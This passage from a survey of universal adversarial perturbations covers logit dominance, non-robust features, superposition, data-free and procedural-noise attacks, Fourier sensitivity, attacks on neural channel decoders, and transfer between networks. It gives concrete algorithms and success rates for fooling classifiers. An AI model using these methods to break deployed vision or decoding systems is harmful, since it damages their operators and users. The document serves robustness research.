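The formula is easiest to interpret for an imaginary network whose logits simply add, so that L_c = L_a + L_b. If L_a and L_b are uncorrelated, then

r(L_a, L_c) = σ_a / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)

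and the same holds for b with the two swapped. If b's logits vary twice as much as a's, the correlations are 0.45 for a and 0.89 for b. Logits don't add like this in a deep network, so the group checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs.

For one pair of photographs on VGG-19, the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with one photograph and 0.19 with the other, and the network gave it the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". In a repeat with 1,000 random pairs, the sum received the label of one of its two parts in 445 cases, and in 96% of those it was the part with the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the sum received a third label, and the two correlations were closer together, averaging 0.63 and 0.33 compared with 0.74 and 0.27 in the 445. The method therefore works best when the sum correlates much more strongly with one input than with the other.

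Random noise did not dominate the logits. When the group added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean photograph.

Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" to a photograph. The logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and almost not at all with those of the photograph. They concluded that the universal perturbation contains the features and that the image behaves like noise to the perturbation, even though a person looking at the sum sees little except the photograph.

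Raising the sea-lion logit alone could not produce this result. In the additive network, with 1,000 labels, that logit would have to rise by about 315 times the usual spread of the photograph's logits to bring the photograph's correlation down to 0.1. The perturbation evidently changes many logits at once.

Untargeted universal perturbations also dominated the photograph, but less strongly. When the perturbation was computed for a single image, the photograph remained dominant and the perturbation's own logits correlated only weakly with those of the perturbed photograph, yet the network still gave the wrong label. The group suggests that such a perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its own image, which would also explain why it seldom works on others. Their main plots all show one photograph on one network, though they report further cases in a supplement.

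### Attacking with the wrong photographs

If photographs are only noise to a universal perturbation, an attacker should not need the right ones to compute it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking their base sets from COCO and VOC, two collections of pictures of objects, and from Places365, a collection of scenes. They set the ℓ∞ budget at 10 and tested every perturbation on ImageNet classifiers. A shorter account of the same work, by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, gives the targeted success rates, in per cent, averaged over eight target labels:

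| Source of the base set | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6 | 59.9 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 66.3 |
| COCO | 47.2 | 59.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 65.7 |
| VOC | 46.9 | 58.9 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| Places365 | 42.6 | 60.0 | 73.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

Photographs from another collection worked nearly as well as ImageNet's own. The largest drop was 7 points, for Places365 on VGG-19, where results also varied widely between target labels.

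However, blank white images and random noise made worse base sets, so the comparison to noise goes a little too far. The subject of the photographs hardly matters, but a universal perturbation apparently has to be trained on images with the edges and textures of real pictures to dominate them later.

This account does not directly use the decision boundary's curvature, but is compatible with it. Jetley and colleagues had already found that moving an image along a strongly curved direction tends to send it towards one class.

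### Recognisable patterns

Many groups had noticed that universal perturbations look more meaningful than ordinary ones when magnified. Park and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They used a ResNet-18 and ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as birds, trucks and fungi. They computed both kinds of perturbation by projected gradient descent with a chosen target class. They limited the ℓ2 norm to 6 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is 1,530 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 2,000 in the 2016 work.

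The magnified universal perturbations contained bird heads, mushrooms and the outlines of cars. To test whether the network responds to these shapes, the group cut 64 random 80-by-80-pixel pieces from a perturbation and tested each one alone. They first scaled the ℓ2 pieces to the same norm so that differences in strength wouldn't affect the comparison. The pieces with the highest targeted success rates looked most like the target class, though the group judged the resemblance themselves.

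The parts that look meaningless have little effect alone, but they must add something in combination with the rest, because replacing them with copies of the strongest part lowered the success rate of ℓ∞ perturbations.

Universal perturbations are also less sensitive to position than ordinary ones. The group shifted perturbations across 256 images, moving whatever left one edge back in at the opposite edge. Once the shift exceeded eight pixels, the success rate of ordinary perturbations fell to 10%, which is chance level with ten classes, while universal ones kept part of their effect.

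Park and colleagues explain why a universal perturbation still works when it is shifted. A universal perturbation v that works on a photograph x should also work on a shifted copy of x, since the copy is just another photograph. If the network's output depends little on position, as is common in image networks, the output stays wrong when the perturbed copy is moved back to the original position. The resulting picture is x plus a shifted v. Shift tolerance therefore follows from universality and low sensitivity to position, whatever the perturbation contains, so it is weaker evidence for the feature explanation than the recognisable patterns are.

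Repeated runs aimed at the same class produced similar patterns, and penalising similarity inside the network mostly rearranged the same shapes. Training a network to distinguish six kinds of bird and targeting each kind separately produced more variety. One perturbation showed the outline of a chicken, and another showed the neck of an ostrich.

### What a new network can learn from them

Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations. The new network learned less from these than from ordinary perturbations, even though universal perturbations can contain recognisable bird heads and ordinary ones look like noise. Its test accuracy on unaltered photographs was 23.2%, where chance is 10%, compared with 74.5% for a network trained on images with ordinary perturbations.

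Universal perturbations fail on some images, so the group kept only the images on which the perturbations succeeded and reduced the other training set to the same size. The gap was similar under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (78.7% against 26.5%) and on CIFAR-10 (64.3% against 23.3%). All the universal results are above chance, so there is some usable signal, but not much. A ResNet-18 whose internal features stay at their random starting values can exceed 30%.

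The group then varied the number of images in the base set, and the perturbation changed from an ordinary one with a single image to a universal one with many.

| Images in the base set | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the new network (%) | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

The decline is uneven, with a small rise at four images. The group used one training setting for this series, whereas 23.2% was the best result from a range of settings, which may be why 256 images gave a slightly lower figure.

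Park and colleagues suggest that the drop between one image and two occurs because a joint perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in different images. Sharing the budget between the images cannot be the main cause. If it were, a perturbation for two images at a budget of 6 would give about the same test accuracy as a perturbation for one image at a budget of 3, but the accuracy was 57.1% for two images and 76.6% for one.

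Using images that were more alike did not restore the signal either. Test accuracy was 23.9% when each base set came from a single broad class and 27.1% when it came from a single narrow one, such as one breed of dog. Most of the signal was gone by 32 images, before clear shapes appeared in the patterns at around 64.

### Why dominance is not usefulness

The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. The logit correlation measures how strongly a trained network responds to a pattern, while relabelling measures how well the pattern separates the classes in real photographs. A perturbation can therefore dominate the network's response to every photograph without containing strong evidence about its class.

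The feature f from the start of this section shows that a perturbation can dominate a classifier through a feature that barely predicts the label. The average of f is 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, and its standard deviation is about 1. If f is roughly normally distributed, a classifier that uses only the sign of f is right on about 54% of inputs. Adding a fixed perturbation that raises f by 3 makes this classifier give the positive label to more than 99% of all inputs. A new network trained on relabelled images would learn to use f, but it would still be right on only 54% of clean inputs because f doesn't predict the label any better than that.

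Many weak features can be much more useful together. A classifier that combined 100 independent features like f would be right about 84% of the time. Ordinary perturbations can use different features for different images, so a large relabelled training set may expose many of them. A universal perturbation has to concentrate on the few that work against every photograph. This difference would explain both the dominance and the low test accuracy, though neither group counted the features directly.

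The 23.2% figure may also understate the signal. Universal perturbations for one target look alike, so a new network could fit its training set by memorising a recurring pattern, as it would a backdoor trigger, without learning what the pattern shares with real birds. Park and colleagues tried more distinct perturbations and found that accuracy rose only marginally, which counts against this explanation. But the patterns still looked similar despite their attempts to add visual variety, so the check is not conclusive.

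### Leakage of robust features

A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly, though it cannot reverse it. A new network trained on thousands of relabelled images might detect these shifts and so learn from weak versions of ordinary features. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the original experiment with random labels.

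Leakage cannot explain the version in which every dog becomes a "cat", because there the robust features point to the wrong label. It is a more serious concern for universal perturbations, because their total accuracy is only about as large as the amount Goh attributed to leakage. Park and colleagues therefore ran three checks. The first two used ℓ∞ perturbations, for which the accuracy to explain was 26.5%.

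One experiment shifted every label to the next class in a fixed cycle, so that robust features would mislead the new network. The network still reached up to 19.1% accuracy, so some of the signal must come from non-robust features.

In another experiment, they took the features of already trained networks and fitted only a final linear layer to the relabelled images. Test accuracy was 36.9% with features from an ordinary network and 22.3% with features from a network trained to resist attacks. They emphasise that the resistant network's features did not reach the 26.5% accuracy to be explained. But 22.3% is 12.3 points above chance, compared with 16.5 points for 26.5%, so leaked robust features could be responsible for much of the accuracy.

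The remaining check, in contrast, suggests that a universal perturbation does not consist mostly of faint robust features. If it did, amplifying it should eventually affect a resistant network. The group scaled up a perturbation computed on an ordinary network, and it had no effect on the resistant one at any scale. A perturbation of length 30 that they computed directly for the resistant network did affect it.

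These tests may separate the two kinds of feature too sharply. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A faint bird head in a universal perturbation fits this description well, because it resembles something real but is small enough for an attacker to add or remove within the budget.

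### Targets and training methods

Park and colleagues studied only targeted perturbations from one algorithm. They expect untargeted ones to behave similarly, because these usually push most images towards a common label. That is plausible, but untargeted perturbations were less dominant than targeted ones in the 2020 logit correlations, and one untargeted perturbation left VGG-F's predictions spread over many labels. No one seems to have run a relabelling experiment with untargeted universal perturbations or repeated the 2021 test on recent transformers.

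Non-robust features may not be useful at all outside the kind of training that produced them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove noise. They trained networks by all four methods on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned.

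They divided each test accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, although the non-robust features worked well under supervised training. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method, comparable to a backdoor pattern.

Li and colleagues made their images with another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues, who had used it to build a "non-robust" dataset without relabelling. It starts from an unrelated picture and changes it until a standard network's internal response matches its response to the original. Li and colleagues' result does not contradict the 74.5% or the 23.2%, which both come from supervised training, but it changes what those figures mean, because "useful" may only mean useful to a network that learns from labels.

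The evidence about robust features also weakened. Ilyas and colleagues had found that a network trained in the ordinary way on images restricted to robust features resisted attacks fairly well. When Li and colleagues tested one such network under a stronger attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, its accuracy was only 12.37%. If features taken from a resistant network are not reliably robust, some of the 22.3% in the leakage check may come from non-robust features, which makes that result hard to interpret too.

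### Features in superposition

Work from 2025 looks for the cause in how networks store features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, which are the numbers the layer's units produce. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the drawback as interference, meaning that activating one feature partly activates others.

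Three features in a layer of two units can point 120 degrees apart, so activating one at strength 1 changes the reading of each of the other two by −0.5. In a larger layer, suppose 100 features each overlap with the "sea lion" direction by 0.1. A perturbation that activates each of them at strength 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the sea-lion reading. This is as much as a real sea-lion feature adds at full strength, even though nothing in the perturbation resembles a sea lion.

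*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis tested only the effect of robustness training on superposition, by training the network on adversarial examples. That experiment therefore shows that superposition and robustness change together, but not which one causes the other to change.

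Superposition could explain universality. The overlaps between features are fixed in the weights, so if the layers responded linearly, a perturbation that exploits them would add the same false evidence to every photograph. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* leaves open whether a network's non-linear steps reduce the interference or make use of it. Superposition explains the recognisable shapes less well, because interference does not require a perturbation to look like its target. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly on universal perturbations yet. An experimenter could do so in toy models by varying the amount of superposition and measuring whether the fooling ratio of a single fixed vector rises with it.

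## Sensitivity that does not depend on the data

Without using any photographs, an attacker can compute a perturbation that fools an image classifier on about 90% of ImageNet photographs. The effect therefore cannot come from a base set, the images an attacker would otherwise use to compute the perturbation, which suggests that much of universality comes from the network itself. Training images could still be a source, because the network learned its weights from them and any attack that uses the weights depends on them indirectly. Another possible source is the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that a network has before training.

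### The pattern a layer amplifies most

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets ignored labels and decision boundaries and looked for the pattern that disturbs one hidden layer the most. Let f(x) be the list of that layer's outputs for the image x. For a small perturbation v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)·v

where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each input value. To find one pattern for many images, they add up the disturbance over a small base set:

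maximise Σⱼ (‖J(xⱼ)·v‖_q)^q, subject to ‖v‖ₚ = ξ

With p = q = 2, the solution is the ordinary first singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. Khrulkov and Oseledets used an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and set q to 10, so an output that changes twice as much counts 1,024 times as much. They solve the problem by repetition:

1. Start with any pattern v and multiply it by the Jacobians, which gives the change in every output for every image.
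2. Raise the size of each change to the ninth power and keep its sign.
3. Multiply the result by the transposed Jacobians, which gives one number for each input value.
4. Set each value of v to 10 or −10, according to the sign of that number, and return to step 1.

A simple layer shows why a few images may be enough. Suppose each output is the difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour. Adding 10 to every pixel changes no output, while adding 10 and −10 alternately changes every output by 20 in any image. The Jacobian of a linear layer is the same for all images, so a single blank image would reveal this pattern. In real networks, the active units depend on the image, so the method sums over several images.

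Khrulkov and Oseledets computed each pattern from 64 images and tested it on 50,000 others. The best fooling ratios were 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. With only 16 images, their method reached 56% on VGG-19, whereas the 2016 iterative algorithm reached only about 20% with 128 images. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method by limiting how many pixels may change.

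The strength of a layer's amplification, measured by its singular value, predicts the fooling ratio poorly. Two VGG-16 layers had singular values of 6,283 and 1,166, but their patterns fooled the network on 50% and 52% of images. Khrulkov and Oseledets report that singular values are generally larger in the networks that were easier to fool. However, VGG-19 was easier to fool than VGG-16, even though its values are smaller in all four layers they list for both networks. Patterns for layers close to the input tended to work better, and many looked like dense arrangements of edges.

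Small base sets also work without this method, so much of the apparent need for images came from weaknesses in the early algorithms. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), reached a fooling ratio of 96.0% on VGG-16 with 64 images by randomly rotating, cropping and flipping them, and by pushing the logits of the perturbed image away from those of the clean one. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, cutting the base set to 500 images lowered the iterative algorithm's fooling ratio on AlexNet from 84.3% to 48.7%, but the paper's own method fell only from 97.2% to 96.1%.

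The images used to compute a perturbation still affect which wrong label appears. When Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations for VGG-16 from images of a single class, the perturbations were only marginally weaker, but changing the class changed the dominant label. This counts against the conjecture by Moosavi-Dezfooli's group that dominant labels simply occupy large regions of image space. Another result also counts against it, since one perturbation moved 90.1% of images to "brain coral" but random noise moved only 0.1% there.

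### Perturbations computed without photographs

Mopuri, Garg and Babu introduced data-free universal perturbations in *Fast Feature Fool* (2017). Their method looks for a pattern that makes the network's layers as active as possible, on the assumption that the excess activity will drown out the features of any real picture. A later version, described in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, adds the pattern to random noise z:

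maximise E[ Σᵢ log ‖Aᵢ(z + v)‖₂ ], subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

Here Aᵢ is the list of activations in layer i, and E is the average over random draws of z. The logarithm gives every layer the same influence, since doubling a layer's activations adds the same amount whether they were small or large before.

Zhang and colleagues instead use artificial "jigsaw" images, patchworks of flat coloured pieces, as their base set. In their 2025 paper on pseudo-semantic priors, Lee, Song and Son enlarge random crops of the perturbation itself, mixed with noise, and use them as images. They also rotate, scale or shuffle the crops and give more weight to those that the current perturbation affects least.

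The table compares fooling ratios, in per cent, at an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Each perturbation is tested on the network it was computed for. The last row gives results for a strong method that uses photographs.

| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast Feature Fool* | 80.9 | 56.4 | 47.1 | 43.6 | – |
| Jigsaw images, Zhang and colleagues | 91.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 65.4 |
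| Crops of the perturbation, Lee and colleagues | 91.8 | 81.4 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 85.7 |
| Summed gradients, with photographs | 97.4 | 92.1 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 94.0 |

The crops average 90.0%, about six points below the summed gradients, so a base set of photographs helps but is not necessary.

Methods described as "data-free" can still rely on some knowledge of photographs. Lee and colleagues chose the settings of their method using ImageNet's training images. Zhang and colleagues' jigsaw images contain no photographs, but they were designed to be locally smooth and to mix coarse and fine detail, as photographs do. Averaged over the five networks, the fooling ratio was 84.1% with jigsaws of varying coarseness and 79.4% with jigsaws of fixed coarseness, compared with 67.9% for Gaussian noise, 62.1% for flat images and 61.4% for uniform noise. Knowing roughly what photographs look like thus raised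 the fooling ratio by about 20 points, but an attacker without that knowledge could still fool the networks on most images.

The effect also depends on the photograph, because some photographs resist almost every perturbation. Of 50,000 test images, 1,282 kept their label under one perturbation for VGG-16 and 1,307 under another. The two groups shared 1,028 images, compared with about 34 expected by chance. Resistant images tended to contain strong edges or repeated patterns, which may compete with those in the perturbation. This is consistent with the finding that universal perturbations usually dominate the photograph.

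### Patterns drawn without a network

Some effective patterns do not require the network's weights either. Co and colleagues borrowed two kinds of texture from computer graphics. Gabor noise scatters small striped patches across the image. Perlin noise is a smooth random surface S(x, y), which they turned into bands with a sine function:

G(x, y) = sin( 2πφ · S(x, y) )

where a larger φ gives thinner bands. They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind at random and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On Inception-v3, the median Perlin pattern raised the error rate from 22.3% to 57.7%, and the best raised it to 73.2%.

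Zhang and colleagues tried even simpler patterns. A checkerboard reduced average accuracy across eight networks to 25.3%, vertical stripes to 32.3% and horizontal stripes to 35.9%. Accuracy with the checkerboard ranged from 2.3% to 50.5% across the networks.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, perturbed images with Fourier waves, which are regular stripes with a fixed direction and spacing. One wave fooled four ImageNet networks on 35% to 50% of images at an ℓ∞ limit of 10, and on 62% to 76% at a limit of 20. They did not need the networks' weights, but they chose the wave by testing many on images and recording which changed the predicted labels.

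These tests used different budgets and measures, so the useful comparison is between each pattern and random noise at the same budget.

| Pattern | ℓ∞ budget | Measure | Pattern | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise, median pattern, Inception-v3 | 16 | error rate | 57.7% | 27.0% |
| Fourier wave, ResNet-50 | 10 | fooling ratio | 38.7% | 8.5% |
| Checkerboard, average of eight networks | 25.5 | remaining accuracy | 25.3% | 67.3% |

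In all three tests, the arrangement of the pixel changes mattered a lot. The checkerboard's budget was about two and a half times the usual one, so its result is weak evidence about less visible patterns.

### Why convolution might favour repeated textures

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. This gives waves a special role, which is easiest to see along a single row of pixels. If the filter has weights hₘ, its output at position n is Σₘ hₘ·xₙ₋ₘ. Feeding it the wave xₙ = e^{iωn}, where ω sets the spacing of the stripes, gives

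Σₘ hₘ·e^{iω(n−m)} = H(ω)·e^{iωn}, with H(ω) = Σₘ hₘ·e^{−iωm}

The output is the same wave multiplied by a number H(ω), the filter's gain at that frequency. For the filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels, the size of the gain is 2·sin(ω/2), which is 0 when every pixel brightens equally and 2 when pixels alternate between brighter and darker.

Gains multiply from layer to layer. If five layers each amplify one wave by 2 and another by 1.5, the total gains are 32 and about 7.6. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that the patterns amplified most by a stack of linear convolutional layers with several colour channels can be chosen to be single Fourier waves, with a separate strength for each channel. If a layer skips positions, as many do to shrink the image, the patterns are mixtures of a few waves. The proofs assume that the image wraps around at its edges, and they leave out the non-linear steps between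 layers.

Small filters also distinguish poorly between neighbouring frequencies. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained single 3-by-3 filter layers to respond to one wave, the layers also responded to similar waves. This would explain why sensitive frequencies clustered in their experiments, and why an attacker can find an effective wave without trying every one.

The main evidence for the role of architecture is a comparison with fully connected networks, in which every unit of a layer has its own weight for every input. Those networks were mostly not strongly sensitive to any frequency, whereas the convolutional networks were sensitive to the low and middle frequencies on which the universal perturbations published in 2016 concentrated. Tsuzuku and Sato tested only one fully connected design, so the comparison supports their explanation but cannot show which property of convolution is responsible.

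### How much depends on training

The derivation holds for any weights hₘ, which enter it only through H(ω). In an idealised convolutional network, the architecture therefore makes waves the natural candidates for strong amplification, and training determines which waves the network amplifies most. A data-free search finds a pattern that the trained weights amplify, so it gives no evidence that the sensitivity existed before training.

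Tsuzuku and Sato's own results show that a wave's effect can depend heavily on the data. They trained the same architectures on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures of the same size, and attacked both with the same limit on perturbation size. The best wave fooled VGG on 0.1% of digits but 83.7% of clothing pictures, DenseNet on 0.2% and 56.9%, and LeNet on 0.4% and 12.5%. It fooled WideResNet more often on digits (90.2%) than on clothing (48.1%), although random noise alone fooled that network on 55.8% of digits. Because the test pictures changed along with the training pictures, the lower rates on digits in the other three networks may only mean that handwritten digits are harder to confuse.

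One comparison in Co and colleagues' procedural-noise study avoids this problem. It used two copies of Inception-ResNet-v2, one of which had extra training on perturbed images. Both misclassified 20.1% of clean photographs. The same Perlin pattern raised the error rate to 58.2% for the ordinary copy and 45.9% for the copy with extra training. Since the architecture, images and pattern were identical, the difference must come from the weights. The extra training removed only part of the sensitivity, and the rest could come from the architecture or from features both copies had learned.

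Co and colleagues favour learned features as the explanation for why procedural noise fools networks. Networks trained on photographs develop early filters that look like Gabor patches and blobs of colour, and procedural noise resembles a collection of these. Perlin noise often caused networks to label images "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain", which are all textured ImageNet classes. These labels cannot explain most of the errors, because about 80% of Perlin patterns caused no more than 10% of images to receive the same label.

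*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) measured a network's sensitivity to each frequency by taking the Fourier transform of its input gradient. The sensitive frequencies depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A penalty during training could also change them, so the architecture does not completely determine them.

No one seems to have compared universal perturbations in trained and untrained networks, though this would be the most direct test of whether the sensitivity comes from the architecture. The fooling ratio would not be a useful measure, because an untrained network's labels are arbitrary. An experimenter could instead apply the singular-vector method to the same layer before and after training and measure how much the most amplified pattern changes. If it barely changed, the pattern would be due mostly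 to the architecture.

There also seems to be no controlled comparison of data-free sensitivity in convolutional networks and image transformers. Lee and colleagues report results on nine networks, all of them convolutional. An image transformer usually begins by applying the same linear map to every patch, which is equivalent to a convolution that moves one whole patch at a time. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the theorem for layers that skip positions then allows mixtures of up to 256 waves, enough to build any tile that repeats from patch to patch. The theory therefore suggests repeated patterns for transformers too, but does little to narrow down what those patterns look like.

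### A test on radio signals

Universal perturbations also occur in networks that process neither pictures nor textures. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, studied programs that correct transmission errors. A sender adds redundant bits to a message and transmits each bit as 1 or −1. The channel adds random noise, and the decoder has to recover the original bits from the received signal y. The group attacked two transformer decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, by adding one fixed vector v to every received signal, with ‖v‖₂ ≤ 0.001·‖y‖₂. (Their text calls this a thousandth of the signal's energy, but a thousandth of its length would be a millionth of its energy.)

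They computed v in two ways. The gradient method repeatedly moves v in the direction that increases the average loss. The principal-component method computes the gradient qᵢ of the loss once for each sampled signal, after smoothing the loss with random noise, and takes the top eigenvector of

(1/N) Σᵢ qᵢqᵢᵀ

This is the direction d with the largest average value of (d·qᵢ)². Because of the square, opposite gradients reinforce each other. If two signals have gradients of 3 and −3 along the same line, their average is zero, but the average of their squares is 9. The derivation is for a universal direction, since each signal can have its own multiple of d, including a negative one. It does not guarantee that one fixed vector along d will work well.

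In practice, the principal-component method worked better than the gradient method in all 24 combinations of decoder, code and noise level. For one code at the lowest noise level, CrossMPT failed on one message in 17,000 without an attack and one in 3,800 with a random vector of the same size. The failure rate rose to one in 510 with the gradient method, one in 190 with the principal-component method, and one in 30 with perturbations tailored to each signal. The gradient method searches directly for a fixed vector, so it probably did worse because it stopped short of the best solution. The success of the principal-component method suggests that the decoders' gradients share a dominant line, as the perpendiculars to CaffeNet's decision boundary shared a few directions.

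Both methods use gradients at sampled signals, so neither is data-free. But the signals consist of codewords and random noise, so universal perturbations do not require natural images or convolution.

Lei and colleagues also tested hand-designed decoders, which involve no training. A random vector, which is not tailored to any decoder, raised the failure rate of the classical sum-product decoder only from one in 15,000 to one in 14,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The random vector roughly tripled ECCT's failure rate and more than quadrupled CrossMPT's. The universal perturbation computed for ECCT raised the sum-product rate to one in 11,000, but this is weaker evidence of robustness because the group did not compute a perturbation for the sum-product decoder itself. The transformers differ from the sum-product decoder in architecture as well as in being trained, so the comparison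 does not show which difference makes them fragile.

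## Generalisation from one model to another

A perturbation that works on many inputs to one model may not work on other models. For example, one fixed vector can disrupt a neural decoder on many messages but hardly affect a hand-designed decoder for the same code. A universal perturbation works when one model's loss responds to it similarly on many inputs. Transfer depends on whether several models' losses respond similarly on the same input.

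Suppose inputs have only two values, and the table gives the gradient of the loss for two models at two images.

| Case | Model | Gradient at image A | Gradient at image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, not transferable | source | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| | target | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Transferable, not universal | source | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| | target | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

An attacker who has only the source model and image A will choose a perturbation in the direction (1, 0). In the universal case, this perturbation raises the source's loss on both images and leaves the target's loss unchanged. In the transferable case, it raises both models' loss on A but lowers both models' loss on B.

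Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, constructed a case where a universal direction does not transfer. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of perturbations transferred between them. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pair had opposite signs in 3s and equal signs in 7s. The quadratic model could rely on the product of the two pixels, but the linear model could not use the change because neither pixel's sign is informative on its own. Both models still had small adversarial perturbations, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other. A linear model with two labels always has a universal direction, and here that direction had no effect on the quadratic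 model.

Conversely, ordinary perturbations can transfer between models without generalising across inputs. In another experiment by the same group, one-step gradient perturbations for individual digits transferred between two fully connected networks about 94% of the time, although the method does nothing to make a perturbation work on a second digit.

### The gradient-alignment condition

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much of an attack's effect should carry over to another model. Let ĝ be the gradient of the source model's loss at an input x, and g the gradient of the target model's loss at the same input. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ·g. The attacker knows only ĝ, and under an ℓ2 budget ξ the perturbation that raises the source's loss most is

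δ = ξ · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Taking the product with g gives its effect on the target:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ξ · (ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ξ · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would follow g itself and raise the loss by ξ‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

For example, let ĝ = (0.6, 0.8), g = (2, 0) and the budget ξ = 0.5. The attacker's perturbation is (0.3, 0.4), which raises the target's loss by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A direct attack would use (0.5, 0) and raise it by 1. The ratio of the two increases is 0.6, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If the target's label changes only when its loss rises by at least 0.8, the direct attack succeeds and the transferred one fails. With a budget of 0.7, the transferred attack would raise the loss by 0.84 and succeed.

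In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so even a small cosine indicates that two models have something in common. But with a cosine of 0.1, the attacker would need a perturbation ten times as large as in a direct attack to get the same first-order effect.

The ratio depends on the norm. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, had already found the best first-order perturbation for any ℓp budget with p above 1:

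δ = ξ · sign(ĝ) · ( |ĝ| / ‖ĝ‖_q )^(1/(p−1)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The operations apply to each entry separately. For p = 2 this is the perturbation above, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the fast gradient sign method. Under ℓ∞, the transferred share is no longer the cosine but

Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ)·gᵢ / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

In the example, both signs of ĝ are positive, so the perturbation is (0.5, 0.5) and raises the target's loss by 1, as much as a direct attack would. Perturbations therefore transfer perfectly between the two models under this norm, but only partly under the other.

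Averaging over images extends the argument to a universal perturbation v. Adding v raises a model's average loss by about v·ḡ, where ḡ is that model's average gradient. For v to transfer, the source model's gradients must not cancel across images, and the two models' average gradients must point in similar directions. This is only a rough guide, because CaffeNet's universal perturbation was about 40 times as long as a typical minimal perturbation, and the gradient can change a lot over that distance.

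### Six ImageNet networks

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each network's universal perturbation on the other five networks. The table shows fooling ratios in per cent under the ℓ∞ budget of 10, with an added column for the average over those five.

| Computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
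| VGG-F | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 50.4 |
| CaffeNet | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| VGG-16 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| VGG-19 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 | 47.1 |

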